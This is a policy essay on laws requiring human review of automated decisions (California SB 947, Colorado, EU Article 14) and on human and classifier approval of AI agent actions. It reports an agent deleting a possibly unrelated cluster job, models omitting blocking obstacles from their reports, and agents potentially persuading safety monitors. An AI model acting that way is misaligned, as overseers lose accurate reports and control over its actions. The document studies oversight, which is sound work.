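SB 947 was California's second attempt at a law on automated dismissals. The legislature passed SB 7 in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). SB 7 would also have required employers to tell job applicants and workers when they used AI in workplace decisions, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explained at the time. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 947, a narrower bill, in February 2026, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. It requires employers to notify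 workers only after a decision and doesn't require them to notify applicants.

The full text of *SB 947* (2026), reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate it. If the human can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. This gives the reviewer something close to a veto, whereas the California privacy rules require only that the reviewer have authority over the decision, which the reviewer may never use.

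But the reviewer can corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. In the warehouse case, a manager could confirm the software's count of late arrivals from the clock records without opening the personnel file, which contains the notes about medical appointments. The act lists personnel files, witness interviews and the employee's work as possible sources, but it doesn't require any of them. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office promised "independent verification" when he introduced the bill (*McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026), but mentioned only "verification" when the legislature passed it (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

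Even this weaker check could improve the software that employers buy. A manager can check a count of late arrivals, but can hardly corroborate a "disengagement score" of 73 from a model that nobody at the company understands. An employer that wants to act on such scores therefore has a reason to choose a system that shows the evidence behind them.

The employer can also avoid the duty by playing down the software's role. The act doesn't define "primarily", and an employer that treats the output as one factor among several owes neither corroboration nor a notice. McNerney anticipated part of this problem. Once someone shows a court or the Labor Commissioner that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Such a rule would have helped the Uber drivers who lost in 2021 because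 they had not contested Uber's account of its reviewers. But a worker who receives no notice may never suspect that the employer used software.

Drivers for app companies may get no protection from SB 947. An earlier version covered "deactivation" as well as discipline and termination, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026). The final act uses the word only in the clause on proof. Its main duties protect "employees", and app companies generally deny that their drivers are employees. A union can also agree to waive the act if its contract protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

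Before Newsom signed, lawyers for employers were already recommending an inventory of every system that scores, ranks or flags workers, and a trained person to review and corroborate their recommendations (CDF Labor Law, 2026). An employer that follows this advice would at least learn which of its decisions depend on software, something many British employers had not worked out.

### Colorado's wider definition

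Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and never enforced it. The legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May that year. The old act would have imposed a duty of care on companies that develop or use high-risk AI and required risk assessments and reports to the attorney general. The new one replaces those duties with notices about automated decisions and some rights for individuals, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

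Aziz Huq would probably consider this a bad trade, because the new act relies much more on individuals to notice that something went wrong.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) avoids the main weakness of California's privacy rules. It covers software whose output is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't take a company outside the act. If a lender's employee reads every application but gives real weight to a score, the applicant keeps her rights.

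Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must send a notice that describes in plain language what part the software played and explains how to request more information, correct personal data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs to know the main factors behind the output and the system's limitations. Developers must give companies instructions for these reviews, which may help when another firm calculated the score, as in the SCHUFA case.

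This describes a useful review better than either California text does. But the company must offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act doesn't define that phrase. A lender could argue that spending half an hour of an employee's time on a $300 loan is unreasonable. It could also argue that it has received too many requests, which would weaken people's right to a correction when a system makes more mistakes. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027 and could use them to prevent this, for instance by allowing a company to refuse a review only if it reports how many it refused and why.

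The exemptions also give companies a reason to relabel their software. The act exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, as long as they don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. This condition is easy to apply to a spreadsheet but harder to apply to a language model. If a model writes a one-page summary of a loan application and puts two late payments in the first sentence, the summary may influence the employee as much as a low score would. The attorney general may issue examples of what counts as material influence, and a summary like this would be a good one to include.

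The act also exempts fraud-prevention technology and many decisions by insurers and healthcare providers, which are subject to other rules. If the warehouse worker's employer had dismissed him over a fraud flag instead of late arrivals, he might have had no rights under the act.

### The worker and the borrower

The table assumes that each law applies and that the company complies. SB 947 doesn't appear for the borrower because it covers only employment.

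| Person and law | What they learn | What they can ask for | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, California privacy rules | Before its use, that software will decide | An opt-out or an appeal, and an explanation | On appeal, someone who can overturn the dismissal |
| Worker, SB 947 | With the dismissal, that the employer relied primarily on software and a person corroborated the output | A description of his own data | Someone the employer chooses, before the dismissal |
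| Worker, Colorado | Within 30 days, what part the software played | Corrections, and a review if commercially reasonable | Someone with training and power to override |
| Borrower, California privacy rules | Before its use, that software will decide | An opt-out or an appeal, and an explanation | On appeal, someone who can overturn the refusal |
| Borrower, Colorado | Within 30 days, what part the software played | Corrections, and a review if commercially reasonable | Someone with training and power to override |

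The borrower's position in California is weaker than the table suggests. The state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That includes most of what a bank collects from a personal loan applicant, so she may have no opt-out or appeal. Colorado's legislators addressed part of this problem by providing that a similar exemption does not apply to the right to correct data (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026).

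The right to a correction might not help her much anyway. It covers inaccurate facts but not scores or predictions, and a blank address field is not obviously inaccurate. The review is more useful, because she can explain the blank field to someone who has to consider evidence. She also has a good chance of learning what to explain, because federal law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Colorado lets lenders use that same notice to comply with its law if the notice also meets the state's requirements.

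SB 947 leaves California's privacy rules in force, so from July 2027 the worker could in principle benefit from both. But if the manager who corroborates the dismissal also meets the three conditions for human involvement, the privacy rules no longer apply and the worker loses the right to appeal, which SB 947 doesn't replace. He can find out which of his data the software used and contact a person for more information, but he has no right to a second decision. If the manager checked only the clock records, nobody has to consider the appointments when the worker mentions them. He would be better off in Colorado, provided that his employer accepts that a review is commercially reasonable.

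### Fines, warnings and federal opposition

Neither the worker nor the borrower can simply sue. California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the privacy rules. SB 947 names only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers, although lawyers may test whether employees can bring claims under other labour laws. Colorado leaves enforcement to its attorney general and creates no new right to sue. People there can still bring discrimination claims under existing law, and a company can't defend itself by showing that it complied with the new act.

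SB 947's civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose properly corroborating a dismissal costs an employer $150 in staff time, and an employer that doesn't do it has a one in ten chance of being caught. The expected penalty is $50, so the employer saves $100 by skipping the work. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 30% before the penalty alone made compliance cheaper. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, legal fees and a court order, which could matter much more than the $500.

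In Colorado, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company gets a warning and 60 days to fix it before facing a lawsuit, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This is reasonable for a missing notice, which the company can still send. It is harder to see how a company would fix a year of reviews in which employees defaulted to the score, unless it had to repeat them all.

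Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming that enforcing the act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. That gives one person two days a week to write rules and begin supervising every lender, landlord and employer in the state that uses such software. The department may move other staff to the work, but on this budget it will depend heavily on complaints.

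The Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws could weaken all three before anyone learns how well they work. California removed the phrase "artificial intelligence" from its privacy rules, but this might not protect them, since they still cover AI that makes decisions. SB 947 makes some allowance for conflicts by exempting systems that an employer needs to comply with federal requirements on aircraft development and defence. If a court strikes down one of its provisions, the others remain in force.

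Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought, how many companies received a chance to correct a violation and how many failed to do so. This requirement and the 60-day warning period both expire at the start of 2030. The reports don't have to include how many people asked for a human review or how many decisions changed as a result. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, so the attorney general could ask a sample of lenders for those numbers.

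## People who approve the actions of AI agents

The new laws in California and Colorado deal with one decision about one person, such as a refused loan. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and any of them could go wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages to other agents. A common safeguard is to require the agent to ask permission before acting, which is a form of mandatory human review. The reviewer is usually the person who gave the agent the task, so a mistake often damages the reviewer's own work.

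Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts an example from that log. A user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a cluster of machines. The agent looked through the jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. A user who gets a permission request can prevent such a deletion only by reading the name in the command and noticing that it is wrong.

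### What Article 14 requires

The EU's main rule on human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under it, but one that tidies a programmer's files would not.

Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

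- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Overseers must be able to do these things, but none of them requires a person to approve each action. The article is stricter only about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

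The AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this as a duty on providers to enable awareness of the bias. The duty is modest, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve everything. It is also hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has yet set clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise their own bias.

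Parts of the article fit agents poorly. A loan officer can override a recommendation before it affects anyone, but an agent's output may be an email that a customer has already read. The power to "reverse" that output is then of little use, so the overseer has to step in earlier.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU pushed them back in an amendment that took effect six days earlier. The law firm CMS attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products.

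Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, sets rules for the models themselves. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide its models from 2027. It puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

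The draft would fill a gap in Article 14, because a stop button is useful only if the model stops. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and can rewrite it at any time. Even if the model always stops when ordered to, someone still has to notice when it should stop.

### How often users say yes

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The company's earlier article on auto mode gave 93%.

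Like a low override rate, the 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. But it doesn't show that people read the commands, either. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which shows that they read plans. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can compare them with what they wanted. Many of the rejected plans were surely harmless, and the user just preferred another approach.

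People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that these users have shifted from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

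That is plausible, but the reasons people gave the agent for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. The higher interruption rate shows that many of them are paying attention, but not that they would catch a destructive command.

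Human involvement is also lower on more complex tasks. Anthropic had Claude classify actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude tended to label actions as involving a human when they didn't, so both figures are probably too high.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic has since run the kind of planted-error test that the Dutch privacy regulator recommends. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command could not run, even if the tester approved it.

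The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe enough to run. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The company published how often the two disagreed, so it is possible to calculate how often both stopped the command, only one did, or neither did.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
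|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. Even two testers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, and whose mistakes are independent, would together catch only about 25%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if the product interrupts customers less, so its study deserves some suspicion. The testers worked in an artificial environment and risked nothing of their own. Someone whose own customer database is at risk might read the commands more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

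The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had equally little to lose throughout, so their lack of a stake can't easily explain the decline. Habit is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Randomly assigning people to see the dangerous command early or late, and analysing everyone who began a session, would help to separate these explanations.

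### Software that approves in the user's place

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to the classifier. It introduced this "auto mode" in March 2026 and began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. The classifier examines riskier actions, such as most commands and anything that reaches outside the project. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

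Cursor, another maker of coding tools, reached a similar conclusion. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people "stop reading carefully" after enough repeated prompts. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once, so the system seldom bothers users. Gomes and McPeak don't say how many dangerous actions it lets through in practice, which is more important.

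Anthropic reports that, in an early test, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user should be able to judge this better than any software, because the user knows what the request meant. Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 planted commands that the classifier allowed, but they may have lacked this advantage because they were working on someone else's project.

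Evidence from real use also suggests that the classifier works better than routine approval by users, though less strongly than the controlled test does. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

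### The arithmetic of attention

Anthropic writes that its permission prompts asked developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of decisions a day. If a user needs 30 seconds to read a request, work out what the action would do and decide, 200 requests take 100 minutes. Someone supervising several agents could reach 2,000 requests a day, which would take almost 17 hours.

| Requests per day | Time for each | Total |
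|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 seconds | 100 minutes |
| 2,000 | 30 seconds | almost 17 hours |
| 2,000 | 3 seconds | 100 minutes |
| 16 | 5 minutes | 80 minutes |

The third row shows what probably happens when the number of requests grows within the same working day. Three seconds is longer than Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, but too short to work out what an unfamiliar command would do. Reviewing ten times as many requests at the same pace would take ten times as many reviewers, and their pay would cancel much of the saving from using agents.

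The last row depends on choosing what to review. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is 16 out of 2,000 actions, and a person could spend five minutes on each. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions and covers many kinds of agents, so a particular user could face far more or far fewer irreversible actions.

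The volume of work also limits human review at AI laboratories. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic also reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If a colleague could read an engineer's daily output in 20 minutes in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take 15 hours. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work, but they can't read all of it as closely as before at that volume.

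Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's figure because Anthropic counted who wrote the code, while DeepMind counted whether a person took part. A person who gives a one-sentence direction has taken part but may not have checked the result. Measuring review would require recording how long people spent on each change and how many faults they found.

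Programmers can save some attention by reviewing an agent's finished work. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review the results in the morning. This works for code because code can wait for approval before anyone uses it, and automated tests can find many of the faults. In law, medicine or finance, as Anthropic notes, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. A morning review is also too late to stop an email that the agent sent overnight.

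### What carries over from older systems

The most obvious problem that agents share with risk scores and insurance claims is the volume of decisions people have to review. Another is anchoring, because the agent's proposal is usually the first solution the user sees. In the bail experiments, people did better when they made their own prediction before seeing the software's. Users could similarly list the files and systems a task should affect before the agent starts. Software could then flag any action outside that list, and users could judge it against their own standard.

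Users who approve an agent's actions can also end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. If a user approves a deletion as the 180th request of the day, the record will show that a human authorised it. Punishing users won't make later requests any easier to read.

Appeals mostly don't work as a check on the actions of AI agents. Someone whose computing job an agent deleted on a shared cluster may notice only that the results never arrived. Article 22 of the GDPR seldom helps, because deleting a file is not usually a decision about a person. Without complaints to expose faults, the organisation has to look for them itself.

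*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Its review of 89 sources found few documented systems that reliably achieve all three. One of the main gaps it identifies is the lack of a limit on the combined effect of permitted actions. A manager might sensibly approve each of 40 refunds of $50 and still not want an agent to give away $2,000 in an afternoon. Approving actions one at a time can't prevent this unless someone also tracks the total.

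The Uber drivers already faced irreversible harm, because they could not recover the days of work they lost while blocked. A lender can still grant a loan after refusing it, but nobody can restore a database that an agent deletes if there is no backup. Reviewing the deletion afterwards helps only the next user, so any human check has to come before the action.

### When the reviewer relies on the agent's report

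An official checking a risk score can often read the file it was based on. But a person supervising an agent through a thousand steps usually reads the agent's summary, because reading the full record would take nearly as long as doing the work. The quality of the review therefore depends on what the agent included in that summary.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as their predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

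Suppose an agent has to add up a company's spending for the year, but the file for March is missing. It adds up the other eleven months and reports the total without mentioning the gap. A manager can check the sum, find the report clear and approve it, and the figure will still be wrong. The manager had the time, competence and authority that regulators ask for, but didn't know that March was missing. This can happen even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone.

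The results come from two tests, and the improvement with added instructions suggests that developers can reduce the problem. Still, the results show that a model can become harder to supervise even as its behavior improves in most other respects. A company that measures only how often its agents break rules would not detect this.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because its developers worried that the agent could talk it into a bad decision. A human reviewer could similarly read a plain record of what changed before reading the agent's account. For the spending report, a list of the files the agent had opened would show eleven names instead of twelve. But someone has to decide what belongs in the record, and a manager who doesn't know there should be twelve files won't notice that one is missing.

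Reviewing an agent's actions gets harder when the agent knows more than the reviewer. If an agent proposes a change to a system that nobody on the team fully understands, the reviewer can't judge whether the change is technically right. They can still ask whether the task requires it, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Those questions need knowledge of the organisation more than technical skill, so people may be able to answer them for longer as agents improve. But the answers won't reveal a subtle flaw in a change that looks authorised and harmless. Guarding against such flaws takes tests, a second system that works differently, or limits on what the agent can reach.

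### Approval for rare, consequential actions

The case for keeping some approvals is that a reviewer with 16 requests, rather than 2,000, has time to open the records and call the colleague who owns the job. The user's knowledge of what they meant also matters most when the action can't be undone. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes using auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but he checks Claude's work himself when it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

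Human approval of an agent's actions should not depend on the agent deciding when to ask. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing the checkpoints, where work pauses for human input, into a specification that other software enforces. For example, a company could require a person to approve every payment above a certain amount, regardless of the agent's assessment.

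Critics can answer that approvals give false assurance even when they are rare. If one in 1,000 consequential requests is dangerous, a reviewer who sees 16 a day will see a dangerous one about every three months. By then the reviewer may have approved hundreds of harmless requests and formed the same habit as Anthropic's testers. The company still tells its customers that a human approves everything important, and may spend less on backups or on restricting the agent's access. The reviewer also never sees a dangerous action that the rules classed as routine, just as a British recruiter never sees the good applicants whom the software ranked low.

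Anthropic has argued against laws that require a person to approve every action, saying they "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its data support this, although the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. This is not an argument against Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively but leaves the method open. It also doesn't justify dropping approvals for the few actions that could do lasting damage, because nobody has yet tested how well people review 16 requests a day about their own work.

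That test would be fairly easy to run. A company could send each reviewer one fake dangerous request a week among the 80 or so real ones, make sure it could never take effect, and record how many its staff caught. Knowing that a fake was coming might also keep reviewers alert. In a year, a team of ten would review about 500 fakes, enough to tell a catch rate of 15% from one of 80%. The EU still lacks a clear standard for "effective" oversight, and it has until December 2027 to decide whether to require developers and their customers to produce a figure like this catch rate.
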